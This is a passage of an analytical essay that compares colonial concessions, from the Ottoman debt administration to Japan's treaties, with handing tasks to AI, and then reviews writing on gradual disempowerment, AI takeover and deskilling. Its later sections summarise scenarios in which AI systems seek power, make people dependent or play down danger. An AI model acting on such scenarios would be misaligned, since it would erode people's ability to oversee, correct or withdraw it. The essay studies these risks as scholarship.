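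The Ottoman government owed more than Egypt and had stopped paying by 1876, yet no creditor country occupied its capital. In December 1881 the government agreed with its bondholders to cut the debt roughly in half. In return it gave them the revenue from salt, tobacco, alcohol, stamps, silk and fish in certain areas. The Ottoman Public Debt Administration, whose council consisted mostly of the bondholders' representatives, collected the money. By the eve of the First World War the administration employed nearly 9,000 people, more than the Ottoman finance ministry.

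The agreement let the Ottoman government borrow again at much lower rates. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2010), in *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment*, find that this was typical of countries that lost control of their finances or faced gunboats after defaulting between 1870 and 1913. These countries improved their fiscal discipline and spent no further time in default, and the estimated risk of default on their new bonds fell sharply. Some of the improvement may have had other causes. The Ottoman debt, for example, became safer partly because it was now half the size.

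The finding suggests another reason why foreign financial control might last. If investors lend cheaply because foreigners collect a country's taxes, a government that expels the collectors can expect to pay more for its next loan. It may therefore choose to keep them even if nobody threatens to invade.

### Defaulters that kept their sovereignty

Many governments defaulted without losing control of their revenue. Most of the new Latin American republics stopped paying their foreign loans in the 1820s, some of them for decades, but they continued to collect their own taxes. In the 1840s many Southern states of the United States defaulted on bonds they had sold abroad. Mississippi repudiated some of its bonds and never paid them. British investors could refuse to lend to it again, but they could not take over its treasury.

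The same states later formed the Confederacy, whose president, Jefferson Davis, had defended repudiation. Weidenmier (2004), in *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*, shows that the Confederacy still sold cotton-backed bonds in England, largely to settle overdue bills with gun contractors who had cut off its credit. It was still making payments in March 1865, weeks before its capital fell. The Confederacy needed the contractors' guns, even though they could not invade it. But the bonds covered less than 2 per cent of its spending, and Weidenmier concludes that the threat of such sanctions can support only a small amount of lending.

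Researchers also disagree about how often creditors could count on armed help. Michael Tomz, in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), argues that governments seldom used force simply to collect their citizens' loans, and that investors did not expect them to. France, for instance, invaded after Mexico suspended debt payments in 1861, but Napoleon III also wanted to install an emperor there. Tomz's disagreement with Mitchener and Weidenmier is partly about motive. Foreign control may well have improved repayment even where the foreign government intervened for other reasons.

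Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902 over unpaid debts and other claims. Hinrichsen explains in *When Nations Can't Default* that a Hague Convention of 1907 introduced the Drago Doctrine, the principle that states should not use armed force to collect debts from other states. The convention still allowed force against a debtor that refused arbitration.

Newfoundland, a British dominion, gave up self-government because of debt, without any military threat. By 1933 it was spending more than 60 per cent of its revenue on interest. It considered a partial default, but the British government opposed this, partly because it feared a default would damage the credit of the rest of the empire. Britain offered to help with the debt if appointed commissioners governed the island until it could support itself, and Newfoundland's legislature voted to accept. The commissioners took over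 in February 1934. Newfoundland's finances recovered during the Second World War, but it never became a self-governing dominion again. In 1948 its voters narrowly chose to join Canada as a province.

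## Concessions that were taken back

Newfoundland never recovered its self-government, but several states did take back rights they had granted to foreigners. Iran cancelled a tobacco monopoly within two years of granting it. Japan spent four decades getting rid of the foreign courts and fixed tariffs in its treaties of the 1850s. In 1914 the Ottoman government renounced privileges that went back almost four centuries, but its Turkish successor had to win a war before the other powers accepted this. Iran's concession was the most recent when it ended and the easiest to end, although the shah went into debt to do it. This is consistent with the four mechanisms building up over time.

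### Iran's tobacco monopoly

In March 1890 Naser al-Din Shah gave a British officer, Major G. F. Talbot, a monopoly over the production, sale and export of Iranian tobacco. In return, Talbot promised £25,000 immediately, £15,000 a year and a quarter of the profits left after a 5 per cent dividend, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tobacco Revolt*. He sold the monopoly to a syndicate, which resold it that November to the Imperial Tobacco Corporation of Persia for £300,000. In its prospectus, the corporation forecast a net profit of more than £370,000 a year, much of it at the expense of Iranian growers, dealers and smokers.

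The Hawaiian sugar treaty had cost each American about a cent, so few had reason to fight it. In Iran, the tobacco monopoly threatened to take away merchants' trade, and the merchants had close ties with the Shia clergy. Protests and riots spread through the main cities in 1891. In December a ruling issued in the name of the cleric Mirza Hasan Shirazi forbade tobacco, and smokers obeyed it. The shah cancelled the concession on 5 January 1892, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Concessions*.

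None of the four mechanisms had taken hold in those 22 months. The corporation owned houses, machinery and stocks of tobacco that Iranians could use without its help. Farmers and merchants still knew how to grow and sell the crop, and Iran owed the corporation nothing. Some courtiers may have profited from the grant, but they could hardly defend it once the country had stopped smoking.

The shah still had to pay the corporation, which demanded £650,000. He offered £300,000, and they settled on £500,000. Hansard reports that the Foreign Office minister James Lowther defended the figure in the House of Commons by adding up the corporation's costs: about £139,000 for its property in Iran, £55,000 for salaries and other expenses, and £300,000 for the monopoly itself. But Hansard also records him saying three days earlier that the corporation had paid only £83,000 of that £300,000 in cash and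 the rest in its own shares. The cash costs he identified therefore came to £277,000, which the shah's first offer would have covered, though this excludes whatever the corporation had spent in London.

Several MPs concluded that British pressure explained the extra £200,000. Lowther replied that the government had pressed only for arbitration, which the contract allowed. But according to Hansard, he had told the House earlier that day that Britain's representative in Tehran considered £500,000 a fair amount. A weak government could easily take such an opinion as a demand.

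To pay the compensation for cancelling Talbot's concession, the shah borrowed £500,000 at 6 per cent from the Imperial Bank of Persia and pledged the customs revenue of the Gulf ports. Hudson (2026) writes in *Persia’s Monopoly Concessions to Britain, 1872-1901* that this was Iran's first significant foreign debt. The interest was £30,000 a year, twice the fixed rent that Talbot had promised the shah. The bank existed partly because of an earlier cancellation. In 1872 the shah granted Baron Julius de Reuter control of most of Iran's natural resources for 70 years, but he cancelled the grant the next year and kept Reuter's £40,000 deposit. The bank concession of 1889 went to Reuter, and one clause required the deposit to be returned, according to Curzon in *Persia and the Persian Question*.

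In 1900 Russia lent Iran enough to repay the Imperial Bank, in return for a pledge over most of the remaining customs revenue and a veto over Iran's borrowing from anyone else. Iran had ended the tobacco concession before any of the four mechanisms could take effect, but paying for the cancellation set off the fourth mechanism.

Although he had to pay the £500,000, the shah also had some protection from British force. *Tobacco Protest, Iran* explains that neither Britain nor Russia could conquer the country because the other would have opposed it. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Great Britain* warns against giving this rivalry all the credit and points to the resilience and adaptability of the Iranian government.

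A later concession, for oil, was much harder to end. In 1901 Iran gave the Englishman William Knox D'Arcy the right to extract oil from most of the country for 60 years. When Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, the company that held the concession was running a huge refinery at Abadan and had influence over the tankers and buyers that Iran needed. Its foreign technicians left, and a British-led boycott stopped nearly all exports. Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, in 1953. The next year a foreign consortium took over the running of the industry, though Iran kept formal ownership. The comparison with tobacco suggests that the concession's age mattered, although Britain also had far more at stake in oil and had American help.

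### Japan's treaties

Japan's treaties provided for consular courts and, from 1866, held most import duties to 5 per cent. Japan began its campaign to revise the treaties in 1871, according to Hoare's *Japan undermines extraterritoriality*. It wanted to regain control of both its courts and its tariff.

The treaty powers had an argument for consular courts, since in the 1850s Japanese officials commonly tortured suspects and the country had no published criminal or civil code of the kind Europeans recognised. The new government abolished judicial torture in 1879, brought a French-style penal code into force in 1882 and adopted a constitution in 1889. A civil code modelled mainly on German law followed in the 1890s. Japan hired foreign jurists to help draft these laws, but it could dismiss them, and Japanese judges ran the courts.

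Foreign merchants in the treaty ports were dissatisfied with Japan's new legal codes. In 1881 the *Japan Gazette*, an English-language newspaper in Yokohama, objected that the codes did not provide for trial by jury. The merchants were the group that might have preserved the treaties, but they had little influence on the British or Japanese government. They held a large protest meeting in September 1890, but the biggest trading firms stayed away. Neither government consulted them about the treaty that ended their privileges.

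Other foreigners wanted to trade and travel outside the ports, and Japan would open the interior only if the consular courts were abolished. Hoare finds that the foreign powers were ready to give up the courts by 1886. But they still wanted foreign judges to hear some cases, and this caused such anger in Japan that the government dropped the idea. As Japan's legal codes and institutions developed, it offered fewer safeguards.

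On 16 July 1894 Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan. Fighting between Japan and China began nine days later, so Japan's victory in that war cannot explain the British decision. American Foreign Relations' *Extraterritoriality Japan* notes that the end of the consular courts coincided with this victory and with Japan's rise as a major power. That timing may fit the United States better, since it signed in November 1894, when Japan was already winning. Britain may have expected Japan to be a useful counterweight to Russia, or feared that Japan would repudiate the old treaties.

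In *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty*, Kayaoglu (2007) compares Japan with China and argues that a state-based legal system was the key to whether Western governments gave up their courts. The timing supports this for Japan. The new treaties could not take effect for at least five years, during which Japan had to finish bringing its codes into force, and the consular courts closed in summer 1899. But the codes probably persuaded the powers partly because Japan could offer access to its interior in return. Without that offer, Britain would have had less reason to decide that Japanese courts were good enough.

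The army mattered more in gaining control of the tariff. The 1894 treaty with Britain still fixed the duties on many goods, but it ran for only 12 years after taking effect, so Japan could let it expire rather than break it. By the time it expired in 1911, Japan had defeated Russia and had been Britain's ally for nine years. Japan then gained control of its tariff, though it allowed Britain some concessions, according to Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues (1999) in *The revision of Japan's early commercial treaties*.

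Japan's restraint in borrowing probably did not persuade any foreign power to give up its concessions, but it kept foreign creditors out of the negotiations. Japan issued loans in London in 1870 and 1873 and did not borrow there again until the late 1890s. In 1879 the former American president Ulysses Grant advised the emperor to avoid foreign loans, warning that European powers used them to gain control over weaker countries. Japan later borrowed about £82 million abroad to fight Russia and still regained control of its tariffs, so a large foreign debt alone did not keep the concession in place. By then Japan had an army, a navy and reliable tax collectors.

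### The end of the Ottoman capitulations

The Ottoman government also reformed its laws, and started earlier, adopting a commercial code in 1850 and a penal code in 1858, both on French models. The European powers nevertheless kept their consular courts for another half-century. This counts against an explanation based on law codes. But religious courts still handled much of Ottoman law, so Kayaoglu could reply that the state had not yet built a single legal system.

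By 1914 the Ottoman Empire had most of the problems that Japan had avoided. An agency run by its creditors collected important taxes, foreign companies owned many of its railways and ports, and merchants under foreign protection had an interest in keeping the capitulations. The empire did have its own army, although German officers were helping to train it.

The First World War gave the Ottoman government an opportunity to end the capitulations. On 9 September 1914 it told the powers that they would end on 1 October. Papers Past's *Attitude of Turkey*, a news report from that month, recorded that the government said it wanted only judicial, economic and fiscal freedom. Germany protested as strongly as anyone, although it had signed a secret alliance with the empire in August. Papers Past's *Turkey's Capitulations* reported that President Woodrow Wilson refused to accept the decision. None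 of the powers did much about it, because Germany needed an ally and Britain, France and Russia still hoped to keep the empire neutral. The government raised import duties from 11 to 15 per cent without asking permission.

The abolition lasted only until the empire lost the war. The Allies occupied Istanbul and restored the capitulations, and the peace treaty they imposed in 1920 confirmed them. Turkish nationalists under Mustafa Kemal rejected that treaty and defeated a Greek invasion in 1922. According to the Qatar Digital Library, British residents of Istanbul meanwhile issued a memorandum on the capitulations that covered schools, banks, insurance and customs as well as courts. The residents had a great deal to lose, but they depended on governments that did not want another war.

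Article 28 of the *Treaty of Lausanne* (1923) abolished the capitulations completely. Allied troops were still on Turkish soil when the parties signed, and the *Protocol relating to the evacuation of the Turkish territory* (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1923) arranged for them to leave. In return, Turkey froze its tariff for five years, agreed to employ foreign legal advisers for the same period, and took over a share of the Ottoman debt. It adopted a civil code based on Swiss law only in 1926, after the consular courts had gone.

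By then, the capitulations had lost most of their local constituency. Many of the merchants who had enjoyed foreign protection were Armenian or Greek. The Ottoman government deported and killed most of its Armenian subjects from 1915 onwards. Most Greek Orthodox Christians outside Istanbul fled or had to leave under a population exchange agreed in 1923. The government had other motives, but the killings and expulsions also removed many of the people with most reason to defend the capitulations.

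### Nine concessions compared

The ratings below are rough judgements of how strongly each mechanism operated when the grantor tried, or might have tried, to take back its right. China is the grantor in the Hong Kong case.

| Concession | Fixed works | Lost forces or skills | Local groups | Debt | Holder's force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, tobacco | little | none | little | none | limited by Russia | cancelled after 22 months for £500,000 |
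| Japan, courts and tariff | little | none | little | little | strong, then declining | recovered after 41 and 53 years, in return for opening the interior |
| Ottoman capitulations | some | little | some | strong | suspended by war in 1914, restored in 1918 | ended nine years after the renunciation, at the cost of a war |
| Carnatic, defence | none | strong | little | strong | strong | annexed after 35 years |
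| Hyderabad, Berar | little | strong | little | strong until 1860 | strong | never recovered |
| Hawaii, trade and Pearl Harbor | strong | none | strong | little | strong in 1893, then unused | annexed after 22 years |
| Egypt, control of finances | some | little | little | strong | strong | occupied in 1882, last troops left in 1956 |
| Suez Canal | strong | little | little | none | blocked by the United States | seized after 100 years, with compensation |
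| Hong Kong, New Territories | strong | some | some | none | weak | recovered at the end of the lease, with limits for 50 years |

A concession's age alone is a poor guide to whether it can be taken back. The Suez concession was a century old when Egypt ended it, while Hawaii lost its independence 22 years after the sugar treaty took effect. Most grantors that recovered their rights had kept the ability to do the work themselves or could acquire it quickly.

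No single mechanism was clearly enough to make a concession permanent. Having the canal built on its land did not keep Egypt tied to the canal company, and a shortage of senior Chinese officers delayed China's takeover of its customs service but did not prevent it. Mississippi and the early Latin American republics defaulted on their debts and still kept control of their taxes. Newfoundland is the best evidence that debt alone can be enough, since nobody threatened it with force, but its own legislature voted to give up self-government. The role of local groups is the hardest to judge. Hawaii's planters stayed in power without American support, but American troops had landed when they first seized it.

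### Superior force

Force could decide the outcome without the mechanisms. Wellesley took half of Awadh from a ruler who had largely paid his bills, and Britain kept Berar long after cancelling the debt that had justified taking it. The Ottoman capitulations followed the military balance almost exactly. They ended when the powers were fighting one another, returned with the Allied occupation, and ended again once Turkey had a victorious army.

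Other cases fit this explanation badly. Kayaoglu points out in *Legal Imperialism* that the Western powers never imposed consular courts on Latin America, although its states were often weak and foreigners there demanded similar protection. Small countries such as Belgium, Greece and Switzerland had the right to such courts in the Ottoman Empire or China. In 1905 a bomb meant for the sultan killed 26 people, and an Ottoman court sentenced a Belgian, Charles Edouard Joris, to death for it. Belgium insisted that only its own consular court could try him. The Ottoman government eventually released him, although Belgium could hardly have attacked the empire.

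A defender of the force explanation would answer that stronger countries backed Belgium. Kayaoglu asks why they would have taken on the burden of protecting a competitor's rights, and argues that Western governments saw these courts as something a "civilised" state was entitled to in a non-Western one. Both accounts are probably partly right. If the Ottomans had got away with defying Belgium, they might have tried the same with France, so the great powers had a selfish reason to help. But that doesn't explain why they left Latin America out.

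The holders gained power by acting together. Under the most-favoured-nation clauses in Japan's treaties, a right granted to one country also went to the others. In 1873 Italy was willing to give up some legal protection in return for access to Japan's silk districts, but the other powers talked it out of the deal. Five years later the United States agreed to restore Japan's control of its tariff if the other powers did the same, but they refused. A grantor facing such a group had to persuade nearly all its members or wait for them to fall out.

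Force also depended on the mechanisms. In the Carnatic, for example, the Nawab had paid for much of the Company's army. Attributing such a case to force alone leaves out how the holder became so strong.

### Which cases historians remember

Historians know how each of these stories ended, and a concession that destroyed a kingdom makes a better book than one that quietly lapsed. This can make permanence look far more common than it was. Let p be the true share of concessions that became permanent, a the chance that a historian writes about a permanent one, and b the chance for one that the grantor took back. The share of permanent concessions in the history books is then:

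pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If only 20 per cent of concessions became permanent, but historians write about 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others, then 69 per cent of the ones readers encounter will be permanent.

Few people remember the routine reversals or cite them as lessons about sovereignty, perhaps because nothing went wrong. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, Iran's government leased out its customs administration early in the Safavid period, which began in 1501. It later took the customs back under direct management, then leased them out again in 1674.

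Kayaoglu lists all 16 non-Western countries where Britain had consular courts, which is a better guide than a collection of famous cases. Only five of them ended the courts by negotiation: Japan, Turkey, Iran, Thailand and China. They took between 43 and 110 years to do so. In the other 11, the courts ended when a foreign state occupied the country or made it a protectorate, so most of the countries that granted this right never recovered it for themselves.

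However, the list does not show that the courts caused these countries to lose their independence. Britain took over only three of the 11: Zanzibar, Tonga and Egypt. Other powers, including France in Algeria and Japan in Korea, took the rest, and they might have done so even if no foreign consul had ever tried a case there. The list also covers only one kind of concession and one holder, so it does not show how often states recovered ports, loans or military bases.

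Hindsight can distort how we explain a case as well as which cases we choose. Anyone who knows that the Nawab lost his state will look for the debts and lost regiments that led to it, and may overlook similar problems in a state that survived. The ratings in the table have this weakness too. The Ottoman Empire helps correct for it, because an observer in the summer of 1914 would have found foreign tax collectors, foreign railways and protected merchants, and might well have called the capitulations permanent.

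### How the mechanisms reinforced one another

The mechanisms did most harm when one of them blocked the repair of another. Consider a ruler who collects 100 a year, has to spend 70 on other things, and needs 60 to build an army of his own. He can save the money in two years. If he pledges a fifth of his revenue to a creditor, he has only 10 a year to spare and needs six years. If he pledges 30 per cent, he can never build the army at all. In general, with revenue R, other spending E, a pledged share z and an army that costs A, rebuilding takes:

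A / ((1 − z)R − E)

The time rises slowly at first and then without limit as the spare revenue approaches zero. The reversal-cost test therefore understates the danger by adding up the costs of debt and lost forces separately. The Nawab's position was worse than the formula implies, because his creditors also made him dismiss soldiers he already had.

In Hawaii, the planters' sunk investment gave them a reason to grant Pearl Harbor, and their profits gave them the political power to do it. In Iran, Reuter's cancelled concession led to the creation of a bank, which later lent the money to end the tobacco monopoly.

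Japan's advantages also reinforced one another. In the 1880s Egypt set aside about half its revenue for creditors, while Japan could spend most of its own on courts, schools and warships. Better courts made it easier to open the interior to foreigners, and the offer to open it helped end the consular courts.

A grantor could recover its right without first removing every mechanism. Turkey first relied on its army, then ended the foreign courts and later regained control of its tariff. It made its last payment on the Ottoman debt in 1954, more than 30 years after the Treaty of Lausanne.

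## Whether handing tasks to AI resembles granting a concession

Some writers compare AI companies with the holders of colonial concessions, although a firm can hand its bookkeeping to an AI system without a treaty or troops. In *The AI Raj* (2025), an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the political scientist Allison Stanger starts from the charter that Elizabeth I gave the East India Company in 1600. It let the Company set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its business. By 1677 the Company had the right to mint coins, and by 1765 it was collecting the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, backed by a private army.

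Stanger thinks technology firms are taking over the work of government in a similar way, but faster. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she expects them to gain control of information systems and critical infrastructure, and to control money through cryptocurrency. She warns of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns".

Her timeline combines grants from two rulers. The English crown issued the charter, but the Mughal emperor granted the right to tax Bengal, after the Company's army had defeated him. Britain took back what it had granted in 1858, when Parliament ended the Company's rule in India, but the emperor never recovered the right to tax Bengal. A comparison with AI therefore has to specify who makes the grant and what would stop them from withdrawing it.

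### The argument in five premises

In the terms of the earlier cases, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone hands a task to an AI system and keeps the formal right to take it back.
2. Using the system raises the cost of taking the task back.
3. The grantor does not notice this rise, or leaves it out of the decision.
4. At some point the grantor wants the task back and cannot afford it.
5. By then the holder is acting in ways that the grantor would not otherwise accept.

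The first four premises describe practical irreversibility, and the fifth explains why it would matter. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards permanent disempowerment does not support the whole sequence.

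Many AI systems are tools, and using one gives it no rights, just as a shop gives no rights to a calculator it buys. The comparison with a calculator works less well for AI agents, which can act in a user's accounts by themselves. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that permission for such an agent should cover a specific task, and that the user should be able to end it without closing the account. If the user can't effectively revoke permission, the arrangement starts to resemble a transfer of the account.

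It is harder to say whether using an AI system that only gives advice resembles granting a concession. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. An AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager still approves the decision. But people who follow advice have not necessarily lost control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot use, treats deference as disempowering only when it has further effects, such as distorting a person's view of reality.

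Taking work back from an AI system can be much harder than changing supplier, so the second premise may hold even though AI services are easy to cancel. In an invented example, an insurer rents a system by the month and has dismissed most of its claims assessors. Running two operations side by side during a changeover costs it an extra £200,000 a month. Moving to another AI supplier takes one month and costs £200,000, while hiring and training new assessors takes 18 months and costs £3.6 million. Competition between suppliers keeps the cost of switching low but does little to reduce the cost of taking the work back.

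Taking the work back can become harder even before the insurer signs a contract. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. In the colonial cases, the loss generally came after the grant. Trials have only begun to measure how much skill people lose once AI does the work.

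Modern grantors may also be better than the Nawab of the Carnatic at foreseeing such losses. A company's board can read about deskilling and ask for an estimate of it. But the company's accounts will record the wages it saves, not the skills its staff no longer practise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in military systems may decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded their authority.

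A formal model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) shows what counting the cost could change. A person has skill θ and the AI system has skill θₐ, both between 0 and 1. The person's skill grows with practice and shrinks with delegation. Over time, the person delegates more whenever:

(1 − θ)² > (1 − θₐ)² + λ

The left side is the loss from working alone. On the right, the first term is the loss from using AI, and λ is the extra penalty the person attaches to delegating. If the person's skill is 0.7 and the system's is 0.8, the losses are 0.09 and 0.04, so someone who ignores the long-run harm delegates more and practises less. If λ is 0.06, the loss from using AI seems to be 0.10, and the person delegates less. A higher λ makes it possible to sustain a high level of skill from more starting points. But if the system improves to 0.95, its loss falls to 0.0025, and λ would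 have to exceed 0.0875 for using AI to seem worse than working alone. As AI improves, people must therefore value their own skill more highly to keep practising it.

Competition may prevent a grantor from acting on a cost it has noticed. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose business to firms that do not. The third premise must therefore also cover grantors who see the cost rising but cannot avoid it, as in Fearon's model of a state that foresees its own decline.

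A task that is hard to take back does no harm if nobody wants it back, and few people regret that they cannot copy books by hand. The fourth premise requires something to go wrong, such as a steep price rise or a run of errors. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may then still have effective decision rights, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Much like Egypt at Suez, a hospital whose doctors still read some scans unaided could probably take the work back. The premise is more plausible for a service that cannot stop while people relearn how to run it, such as an electricity grid.

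The fifth premise fails if the AI system keeps doing what people want. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that handing control to aligned AI, meaning AI that acts in people's interests, could be very good. He writes that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. But a holder that behaves well at first may not continue to, because dependence can change how it behaves. For example, a supplier that charged a fair price while its customers could leave may raise the price once they can't. This reply applies most clearly to a company that profits from the higher price, so its strength depends on who the holder is.

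### Who the holder is

The AI model performs the task, so it is the obvious candidate for the holder of the concession. If it is the holder, the fifth premise concerns misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue aims its developers and users did not intend. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems seek and acquire substantial power, and distinguishes three results. In domination, the systems exercise illegitimate control over what people do. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

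The comparison with a concession is fairly weak if the model is treated as the holder. A company or its investors normally own the data centre and receive the fees, so infrastructure and debt would bind the grantor to them rather than to the model. But if the grantor loses the skill to do the tasks itself, withdrawal becomes harder whoever the holder is.

The company that supplies the model is much more like the East India Company. The supplier sets the price, decides when to retire a model and can refuse to serve a customer. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) argues that a few private firms are effectively writing the rules of a system through which citizens read, remember and decide. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) adds that a developer's early choices about training and access may shape later systems,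 much as an Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the gauge of British railways. All four mechanisms could bind a grantor to a supplier, although the grantor can replace a supplier more easily than it can replace AI altogether.

The holder could also be the firm or official who uses AI to exercise power over other people. A government that decides benefit claims with AI is using authority its citizens delegated to it. The citizens are the grantors, and AI makes the government less dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so need less from their taxpayers.

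If the official holds the concession, citizens who want the task back cannot cancel the contract themselves. A minister may be able to dismiss the AI supplier within a month but not want to. The citizens would have to replace the minister first, and AI may have left them with fewer ways to put pressure on the government.

### How AI suppliers differ from the East India Company

AI suppliers have commercial aims, as the East India Company did, but they have no army to send against a customer who leaves. Force helped to keep most of the permanent concessions in place, so dependence on an AI supplier would probably become permanent less often than those cases suggest. It still could, because Newfoundland's concession became permanent without force.

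Customers can also choose between suppliers, as the Choctaws once could. Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. The Nawab could not copy the Company's battalions, but an organisation with its own copy of a model can keep using it after falling out with the developer. This protects the organisation from a particular supplier, but does not restore the staff who used to do the work.

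AI suppliers are subject to law, as the East India Company was. About 40 per cent of members of Parliament were shareholders in the Company, according to the historian William Dalrymple, whose comparison of it with modern technology firms Common Dreams reported in 2026. Parliament eventually restricted the Company, but too late to help the Nawab's family. A customer who can sue an AI supplier at home has much better protection than an Indian ruler had, but a foreign government that depends on the same supplier may have less than that customer. The rules also vary from place to place. Jedlička contrasts binding rules in the European Union and China with a largely voluntary approach in the United States.

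The biggest difference between AI and a colonial concession holder is that AI can teach the skill it replaces. The Company tried to keep the Nawab's own troops weak, whereas a programmer can ask an AI system to explain the code it has written. This could make taking the work back much faster. But someone who uses AI to finish work sooner has little reason to ask for a lesson, and an explanation can't replace practice. The customer would also lose access to these lessons if the supplier withdrew the service.

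The Nawab chose to rely on the Company's officers and suffered the consequences himself. With AI, the people who lose a skill are often not the ones who decided to delegate. If a hospital manager buys a system that reads scans, the radiologists get less practice and their trainees may never learn to work without it. Jefferson's plan for acquiring Native American land through debt similarly separated the people who made the decision from those who bore the loss.

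This separation makes the third premise more plausible for AI than it was for many rulers. The hospital manager gets credit for the savings this year and may have left by the time the hospital needs the missing skill. Telling the manager more about deskilling would not be enough to change the decision. The hospital would also have to make the manager bear some of the later loss, which means raising λ in the delegation model.

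### Losing influence without anyone seizing it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power even if no AI system tried to take it. They reason that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human beings. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also by being necessary to them. About 60 per cent of American economic output pays for labour, governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse an order.

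If AI replaces this labour, companies and governments lose a practical reason to look after people. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each firm or ministry may adopt AI to keep up with its rivals. The losses also reinforce one another. For instance, companies can use their growing wealth to influence the law. A government that uses taxes on AI to support unemployed citizens may relieve their poverty, but it also gains economic leverage over them.

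Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and in the worst case human extinction. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the laws. Citizens would then still formally hold a power they could no longer exercise, as grantors did in many of the historical cases. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies including mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

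Davidson objects that people could lose their wages without losing control of the economy. People own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all the income will go to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. In his view, the most convincing versions of the thesis depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in control. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a misalignment catastrophe or an extreme concentration of power.

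A defender of the thesis can reply that ownership and office do not always bring control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends them. The example is imperfect, because English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Parliament's side executed one king after a civil war, and another fled abroad when his opponents invited a foreign army. Davidson also constructs a stronger version of the thesis, in which fierce competition leads people to adopt beliefs that excuse handing over more control, and many choose AI systems that play down the danger. He found this version more convincing than he had expected.

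His objection probably refutes the claim that all humans would lose power together, but it doesn't rule out everyone outside a small group losing it. The owners and officials in that group would then be like the holders of a concession, and everyone else could take power back only with their consent or by defeating them.

Davidson also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have AI to help them. This is a good argument for waiting if reversal stays easy in the meantime. If reversal gets harder before the harm becomes clear, the problem may be too hard to solve by the time people understand it.

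Jedlička argues instead that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. He says they describe each change as making the next one worse, but allow too little for the resistance it might provoke. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

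Jedlička does not assume the resisters would win. He thinks AI companies, their employees and the firms that depend on them could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc to defend the system, much as Hawaii's planters defended the sugar treaty. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they grow. The timing of resistance may matter more than its size. Iranians defeated the tobacco monopoly before many of their own people had come to depend on it, while native Hawaiians petitioned against annexation only after losing their government.

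## Whether people lose skills when AI does the work

People who decide late that they want a task back may find that they can no longer do it, or that they never learned how. Suppose a trainee solves 40 out of 100 problems on her own and 80 with an AI system. After a year her employer removes the system and she solves 50, while a colleague who started at the same level and never used AI now solves 60. Her fall from 80 to 50 reflects reliance on a tool, like a carpenter's reliance on a power saw. She hasn't been deskilled, because she solves more problems alone than she did at the start. But she solves 10 fewer than her colleague, and this gap is unformed skill, meaning skill she would have developed by working without AI.

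A study of deskilling therefore has to compare people with their own earlier unaided work, and a study of unformed skill has to compare them with similar people who learned without AI. Much of the research on reliance makes neither comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors read scans less accurately when AI gave them wrong suggestions. Even doctors trained in how AI works followed its bad advice. The doctors relied on AI too much, but the experiments don't show what they could do without it.

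Relying on AI can also do more good than harm. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez also covers, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. But the radiologists also lose nearly half of their practice in reading scans unless the hospitals give them others to read.

### Doctors searching for polyps

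The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the examinations that 19 doctors did without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

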